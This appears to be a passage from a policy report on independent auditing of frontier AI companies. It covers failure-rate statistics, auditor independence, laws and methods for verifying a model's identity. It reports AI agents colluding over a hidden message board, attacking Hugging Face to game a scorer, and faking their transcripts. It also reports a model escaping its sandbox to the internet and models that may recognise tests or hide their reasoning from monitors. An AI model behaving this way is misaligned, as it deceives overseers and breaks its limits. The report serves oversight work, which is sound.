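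A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million dangerous requests. The tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000. The calculation holds only under three conditions, each of which can easily fail: the runs must be independent, they must represent real use, and the tester must notice every failure.

If the 300 runs were ten requests repeated 30 times each, and the model always treated the same request the same way, the tester would have ten observations and the bound would be 26%.

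The test requests may not resemble real ones. If 2% of dangerous requests are in Welsh and the safeguards fail only on half of those, the true failure rate is 1%, but a tester who writes only in English will never see a failure. An attacker who discovers the weakness will write only in Welsh and succeed half the time. The average failure rate is therefore the wrong measure of protection against anyone who can choose what to send. Brundage and colleagues want testers to attack safeguards hard instead of sampling ordinary use.

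If the scoring system catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2%. A company can also get a result with no failures by repeating the test. With a true failure rate of 1%, five separate batches of 300 runs have a 22% chance of including at least one batch with no failures, which the company could then report alone. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the questions, measures and pass mark before testing begins. This prevents selective reporting only if someone independent holds the plan and knows how many batches the company ran.

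A weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities can make the model seem safer than it is. A model that fails 300 times with a simple prompt might succeed with better tools, more time or a thousand attempts to choose from. A bound calculated from those failures then describes the tester's set-up more than the model. An outside tester with three weeks may draw out much less than a criminal group with a year, and there is no agreed way to prove that a tester has found the limit of what a model can do.

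The hardest problem is a model that recognises a test and behaves well because of it. If a model recognises nine tests in ten, only about 30 of the 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the runs give no bound, and more runs of the same kind won't provide one. Testers can make their tests more realistic, keep them secret so that the company cannot train on them, and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. None of these methods is reliable enough yet for an auditor to state a failure rate in real use with much confidence.

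### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would sabotage people's work on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible, and described the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety framework.

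METR's official review began on 20 August and appeared on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of its own internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist and answered further questions in writing and on calls. METR drew on its own earlier measurements of the models. It considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems with its own data, but judged that the data did not match what those systems are meant to detect.

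METR reviewed Anthropic's report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. An earlier draft of the review had raised six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version raised three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

The most useful result came from the checklist. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model that learns to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning is much harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had accepted the first answer would have endorsed a mistake that Anthropic itself had not noticed.

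METR still disagreed with Anthropic about test recognition. It thought the model might recognise tests, or pursue a bad goal, without writing this down, which would make Anthropic's behavioural tests weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR considered this unlikely to matter much, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable, though the second reason does not apply to stronger models.

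The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the public text. They covered how it trains its models and filters training data, how its models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR compared the public and unredacted versions and judged the redactions reasonable. Only two mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and some differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR, though the public text still omits it.

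METR's confidence was limited, partly because it could not verify the computation estimates. To test the checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had managed to interview only one by publication. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's, but one interview is very little evidence, and a company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so.

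Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. In a later pilot with several developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement but warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

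The 2025 review falls between the first two of Brundage and colleagues' levels. METR read the kind of documents a second-level auditor would read, but had to take many of the important answers on trust.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack relied far more on raw evidence. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one of the seven, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

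The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' unauthorised message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

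The investigators also tested whether their evidence was complete, and other auditors should copy the method. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

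METR had already warned in its draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. One miss in 100 gives an upper bound of almost 5% on the missing share by the method above, so the sample supports "at least 95%", and METR's "well over 95%" is a best estimate. Many transcripts also had gaps, so METR lowered its estimate of the activity it had captured to a little over 90%.

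An auditor who samples only one message board cannot detect messages sent elsewhere. The agents had also used other channels, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that those channels were minor.

The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs from capable agents has to consider whether the agents altered them.

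OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main internal model was trained and used. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admitted that it had worried, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

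Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's analysis was often unreliable and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR caught this error and others but expected that some remained. It also could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

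The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but weaker evidence about their reasoning, which METR knew largely through AI-written summaries. It provides almost no evidence about the cause, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training. They had also agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had said a full investigation should cover both questions.

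## Who pays the auditors, and how is their independence protected?

METR did not charge OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it still depended on the company for the transcripts, the computing credits it used to read them, and permission to quote them. An auditor that charges the company it audits depends on it for all of these and for its fees.

### How an auditor comes to depend on a company

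Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, pays its auditor $1 million a year and would normally keep her for four more years. She thinks reporting a serious problem would make Larkfield 30 percentage points more likely to replace her at once, which would cost her $1.2 million on average. If she hid the problem and someone found out, she would lose $10 million in other business. She puts the chance of that at 5%, so hiding the problem would cost her $500,000 on average, $700,000 less than reporting it. If a regulator checked enough of her work to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, hiding the problem would cost her $2 million on average, and reporting it would be cheaper. Reporting it would also be cheaper if Larkfield had no say in who audited it, because the company could not replace her for a harsh report.

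The numbers are invented, and few auditors would calculate so deliberately, but the same pressure can affect an honest auditor's judgement in a close case. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organisations, so one developer's contracts can matter a great deal to them. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

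Shares and the prospect of a job can influence individual auditors. Many people with the right technical skills used to work for a developer and may still hold shares that they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for one later. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that experts' careers have probably crossed. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

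A company can also pressure an evaluator by controlling its access to models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this. Illinois law mandates a yearly audit but does not guarantee evaluators any time with a model before release.

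METR says it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. It also discloses that free access and work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It adds that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. These disclosures help readers judge METR's work, but they don't remove the conflicts.

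### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

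Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a common fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely with real emissions. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

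Average pollution also fell at plants under the new rules, by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely plants vary). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants cutting their emissions.

An auditor's honesty depends a good deal on who chooses her, who pays her and whether anyone checks her work, and this probably holds for AI too. But because the reforms were introduced together, nobody can tell from the results how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the common fund could not assume it would get the same effect.

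This lesson is harder to apply to frontier AI. In Gujarat, each pollutant had a legal limit, and a second team could measure the emissions again. A second team could also check an AI auditor's test scores, dates and log samples, but no measurement can settle whether she was right to call a safeguard adequate. Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants, while there are only a handful of frontier developers and few qualified auditors, so assigning auditors at random could easily pick a firm that lacks the skills or has a conflict of interest.

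A pollution auditor can put a probe in a chimney, but an AI auditor needs the company's help to find most of what she wants to examine. Assigning auditors to companies at random would not give her logs that the company did not provide. Gujarat's regulator could also order a polluting plant to close, which gave the plant's managers good reason to respond to an honest report. No public body in Britain can stop a model's release, so an honest report there could influence a company only through publicity.

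### Who may audit?

Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer will choose its own auditor but may not have a financial interest in the audit firm. That rule alone would not stop the firm from earning most of its income from one developer, or an auditor from owning the developer's shares.

California, by contrast, does not require developers to be audited, but in September 2026 it adopted detailed rules for auditors. *AB 1405* (2026), as published by CalMatters, creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

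A registered auditor must turn down work if a financial, business or employment tie would likely impair her independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie. She may not review a system she helped design or operate, and she may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Her firm may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Her report must describe any important gaps in the evidence and access she received, which gives the company some reason not to create them.

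The rules have weak points. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law dropped this, so an auditor could accept a job there days after delivering the report. The auditor must give the report to the company, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The state may investigate an auditor after a complaint, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following those of their own profession. None of these rules may apply to an organisation that only tests models for dangerous abilities, because that work may not count as a covered audit.

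The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. California's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations after considering their expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the company market rates, but their payment may not depend on the result. This bars a company from paying more for a favourable result, but auditors may still hope for repeat business, which is probably the stronger influence. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example because of a conflict of interest.

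Each designated organisation must send the agency and the state legislature a yearly report on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. Legislators will learn who pays the auditors, but the report doesn't have to include what the auditors found. A developer has some reason to hire one of these organisations, because a court may take an audit into account if someone sues over harm from a model.

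The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation. Virginia also has a claim to be first, because its governor approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September and brought some of their deadlines forward nine days later with Executive Order N-9-26. The criteria for verification organisations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. A legal summary on Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, both more than a year earlier than the law required. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. The order also asked for expert advice by 16 November on whether to place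 verification organisations inside frontier developers.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to give outsiders access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside frontier companies to confirm that a slowdown in AI development was real. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered them the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same day.

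Some experienced auditors dislike the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. He also insisted that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Satisfying both concerns is hard, because an auditor who talks to staff every day will get to know them. Short postings and a supervisor who works elsewhere would probably help.

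Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access. But Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and neither firm's press release addressed the conflict, according to NPR. The evaluators may do excellent work, but if they found a model unsafe, they would damage a product their colleagues help to sell. An auditor under AB 1405 would have to consider whether such a tie disqualified her.

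OpenAI announced its own pilot with four organisations on 16 November. The protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, access and publication.

| Assessor | What it will do | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview, and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
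| METR | Assess a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and the monitoring of it, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training, to find and fix faults | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish |

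The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

This is less than Altman promised, because an OpenAI employee does not normally need permission to speak to a colleague. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

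The pilot gives outsiders some things they rarely get, including unreleased models, source code and training data. Apollo's right to publish is stronger than METR's was in August, when OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

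The rule on interviews is more worrying because it gives the company some control over the evidence that documents are least likely to contain. Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but interviews can reveal things that auditors would otherwise miss. Larkfield's auditor, for example, learned only from an engineer that an executive had been slow to approve releases.

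Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. If a firm helped fix a training run and later judged the resulting model, it would be reviewing its own work. That is fine as long as nobody counts its reports as an independent audit.

OpenAI links the pilot to the White House accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce this promise. The word "or" would also let a company argue that an outside test of one model is enough, without anyone examining how the company makes decisions. Nvidia's signature extends the promise beyond the companies that already worked with evaluators, but the promise would mean more if someone other than the companies decided who counts as independent.

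### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave this reason only verbally and without details, and that talking to METR "was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied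 ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to revoke it afterwards. She too finds the official reasons unconvincing.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement in which the company's research leaders denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. They also supported the main requests in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

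The two accounts seem to partly overlap. OpenAI's wording suggests that contact with an evaluator was part of the case against at least one of the researchers, so the dispute is largely about whether that contact broke a rule and what else happened. The policy, the messages and the record of the investigation could settle this, but OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. METR, which presumably has its side of the correspondence, declined to comment. An evaluator that needs OpenAI's cooperation for its next assessment has good reason to stay out of such a dispute, whatever the messages show.

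Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, which is part of the November pilot. Even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals, its staff now know that a colleague whose job was to talk to evaluators believes he lost it for doing so. The company could reduce the damage by giving employees written rules on what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. A list of approved contacts gives the people on it some of this protection, but other employees may take it as a warning not to talk to assessors.

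### Remedies

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors, as Gujarat's fund did. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, $10 million would pay for several audits at their second level of assurance. However, an industry body would help set up the fund, and contributions would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a finding could stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The United States already uses one to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

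A regulator could assign auditors, rather than letting the company choose them, even if the company still paid. An auditor could then write a harsh report without putting its next contract at risk. Random assignment may be impractical with so few qualified firms, but Illinois could let its emergency management agency choose from a short list after excluding firms with conflicts of interest. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well and enough independence to resist political pressure.

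Rotation limits how close an auditor and a company can become. But a new auditor has to learn how the company works, and knowledge of earlier models can be valuable, as it was when METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Changing the lead auditor every few years would lose less of that knowledge than changing the whole firm. Neither kind of rotation would help much if the company still chose the replacement.

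The accounting oversight board's inspections are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. For AI, a second team could repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, draw its own sample of logs, and check whether the published conclusions follow from the auditor's notes. The law would need to require the developer to give this team access too.

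A guaranteed right to publish would help most against companies' control over evaluators' access. If evaluators can always report how many days they received, what the company refused to show them and where it cut the text, the company can't obstruct their work without the public knowing. SecureBio already does part of this voluntarily in its disclosure about GPT-6 Astra. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, warned Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Someone other than the company would therefore need to settle disputes over redactions.

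Inspection and the right to publish are probably the best first steps, because they would improve the audits companies already commission without requiring many more auditors. Having a regulator assign auditors would do more to remove the financial pressure, but it would require more auditors than now exist. Illinois has until 2028 to decide whether the companies it regulates should keep choosing their own auditors.

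## How can outsiders confirm which models are being trained, tested and used?

Even an independent auditor can examine only the models she knows about, in the form the developer presents. Before a legislature relies on her conclusions, it needs to know which models the developer has, what it is doing with each one, and whether the model that passed the tests is the one people use.

A release date shows when customers got a model, but the developer may have used it internally for months before. OpenAI began reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) in May and June 2026 on several research models it did not intend to release, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them drove the attack in July. A legislator who followed only product launches would not have known this model existed.

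OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September, almost four weeks after describing internal tests of it. By the time of the release, the company was working on later versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that on 28 August the company restarted a large training run it had held back.

Outsiders can examine internal models if the company agrees. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR presumably had to trust the companies to say which models those were, just as California has to trust developers' summaries of the risks from internal use.

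### How a tested model can differ from a deployed one

The weights may differ because companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, gave the same knowledge test to two versions of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The compressed version scored 51.4% and the version with more precise weights scored 58.9%. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

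A developer can also change the system around a model without changing the model's weights. Within minutes, it can rewrite the standing instructions that precede each user's message. It can give the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that the tester's copy lacked.

Safeguards vary the most between versions of a model. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra could turn software flaws into working attacks, but says these results came from a special access programme and do not reflect "the default production configuration". Another test, in which Astra never tried to break into the systems around it, ran without the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers get. OpenAI labelled both differences clearly. Safeguards also differ between customers. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more refusals. When the monitor stops a task, a ChatGPT user may be asked to review it,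 while for a business that connects through OpenAI's programming interface, the task just ends. An auditor who writes that she tested "the deployed model" should say which customer's version she means.

### Which records would confirm each status?

| Status | Records that would confirm it | How the records could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Training logs, dated saved copies of the model, and records of which chips ran which job | The company labels the run as a small experiment |
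| Internal use | Access records for staff and agents, and the computing used to answer internal requests | Several agents share one account |
| Released to selected customers | The release approval, the customer list and each customer's configuration | A customer passes access on to others |
| Generally available | The release approval, the live product and a dated history of its configurations | The company updates the model without changing its name |
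| Paused | The order that defined the pause, and computing records showing when each job stopped and restarted | The work moves to another data centre or continues under another name |
| Withdrawn | Cancelled access, and confirmation from every company that hosts the model | Copies survive elsewhere |

Computing records are particularly useful because they show a lot about a company's activity without revealing much about how its models work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. An auditor could check that claim using records from the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, and compare the result with electricity bills.

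The records need to be detailed, because an entire training run could go unnoticed in monthly totals. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chips could pass California's threshold for a frontier model in under 12 days. In 2020, OpenAI and its co-authors recommended that at least one lab estimate the computing used for a single project in great detail.

### OpenAI's two pauses

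On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". The post did not give the pause's start and end dates. It said the largest planned run was still on hold.

The two-week pause was narrower than a halt to training, since as described it would not have covered internal-only models such as the one behind the July attack. OpenAI separately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then let the jobs resume one at a time under stricter controls. In a later post, OpenAI said that the pause had not halted all research.

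Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) draws on the company's own announcement and briefing. The only outside support in the coverage is for a different claim. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release. This confirms that the government was told about a delay, but it doesn't show that any chips stopped work.

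To settle the claim, an auditor would need the scheduler's records from July and August, the dates on saved copies of the models, and the internal order that listed the runs to stop. The records could also show when the largest run began. OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August, but on 1 September it said it had "restarted" what seems to be the same run. Either the run had begun before the pause or one of the two words is imprecise.

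The second pause was broader and followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

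OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had already been running again for 12 days when MPs questioned the company on 13 October, and the public did not learn of it for another ten days. Requiring companies to report the end of a pause as promptly as its start would close this gap.

Neither report names an outsider who confirmed the dates. OpenAI has given outsiders deep access for other purposes. METR and Redwood researchers spent part of July and August inside the company studying its AI monitoring system, though with escorts and on OpenAI-supplied devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. People with such access could check a pause if their terms let them see the scheduler's records.

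The dates matter beyond OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across labs and countries. A company that slowed down under an agreement to coordinate would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too.

### The shelved release, and models on other companies' computers

Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for release because it refused too little, and added that it "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC. The public can partly check that OpenAI has not released the model, because no product has that name. But the public can't see whether selected customers have access, whether OpenAI's own staff and agents use the model, or whether the company later sells a version under another name.

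Dated test results and the record of the release decision would show whether OpenAI shelved the model for the reason it gave. Access records would show who still uses the model. To find out whether a later product was developed from it, an auditor would need the training logs, which record the saved copy each run started from.

OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to MPs that they do not always control their models when others host them, so a company may not hold all the records of its own models. TVN24 pointed out that the two companies' promises to act on a warning therefore cover only the models they can stop themselves. To confirm that a model had been withdrawn, MPs would need a list of every host, the terms on which each host must shut the model down, and the hosts' own records showing that requests had fallen to zero.

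### Hashes: fixing a model's identity

Records can show what a company did with a model called Astra, but an auditor also has to know whether two files with that name are the same. She can check by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, or to recover a model's weights from its hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a secret model before a test, which lets an auditor detect whether the company swaps the model afterwards.

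An auditor comparing hashes can't tell a harmless change of file format from a new round of training, because both change the hash completely. If the company computes the hash itself, it can also send the auditor the hash of one model while running another, so someone has to confirm that the hash came from the model in use.

### Secure enclaves: showing what ran

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an outsider can confirm what is running inside one.

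1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate so that anyone can recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the most basic code up to the application.
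4. The outsider sends a new random number. The chip signs a report, called an attestation, that contains this number and all the hashes. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
5. The outsider compares the hashes with the ones she expects. If the source code is public, she can rebuild the software herself and work out what they should be. She sends her confidential material only if everything matches.

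For an audit, the program inside the enclave also hashes the model and the test questions, runs the test and attaches the score. The signed result links that score to that model and test. This process keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the auditor.

Both have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to work together to cheat a user. But a flaw in the chip could have the same effect, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. They suggest running an audit on several makes of hardware so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but each extra make adds another place where the secrets could leak.

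### Zero-knowledge proofs: checking without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check which model produced an answer without having to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value much like a hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the auditor's question, expresses every step of the calculation as equations, and produces a short proof that some set of weights matches the commitment, satisfies all the equations and leads to the stated answer. The auditor's software checks the proof without repeating the calculation. A developer that had used other weights would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passed, and the auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

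In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues used such proofs to certify that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on public test data. One drawback is that a developer could train its model on the public data. In the basic method, the developer must know the questions to run the model, but an enclave can hide them from the developer.

The method is also slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. Haochen Sun and colleagues published one of the faster systems, zkLLM, in 2024. It took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 300 test answers would take about three days, and frontier models are far larger. For now, these proofs are more practical for small models, such as a filter that screens requests, than for frontier models.

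### A worked example: does the tested model match the deployed one?

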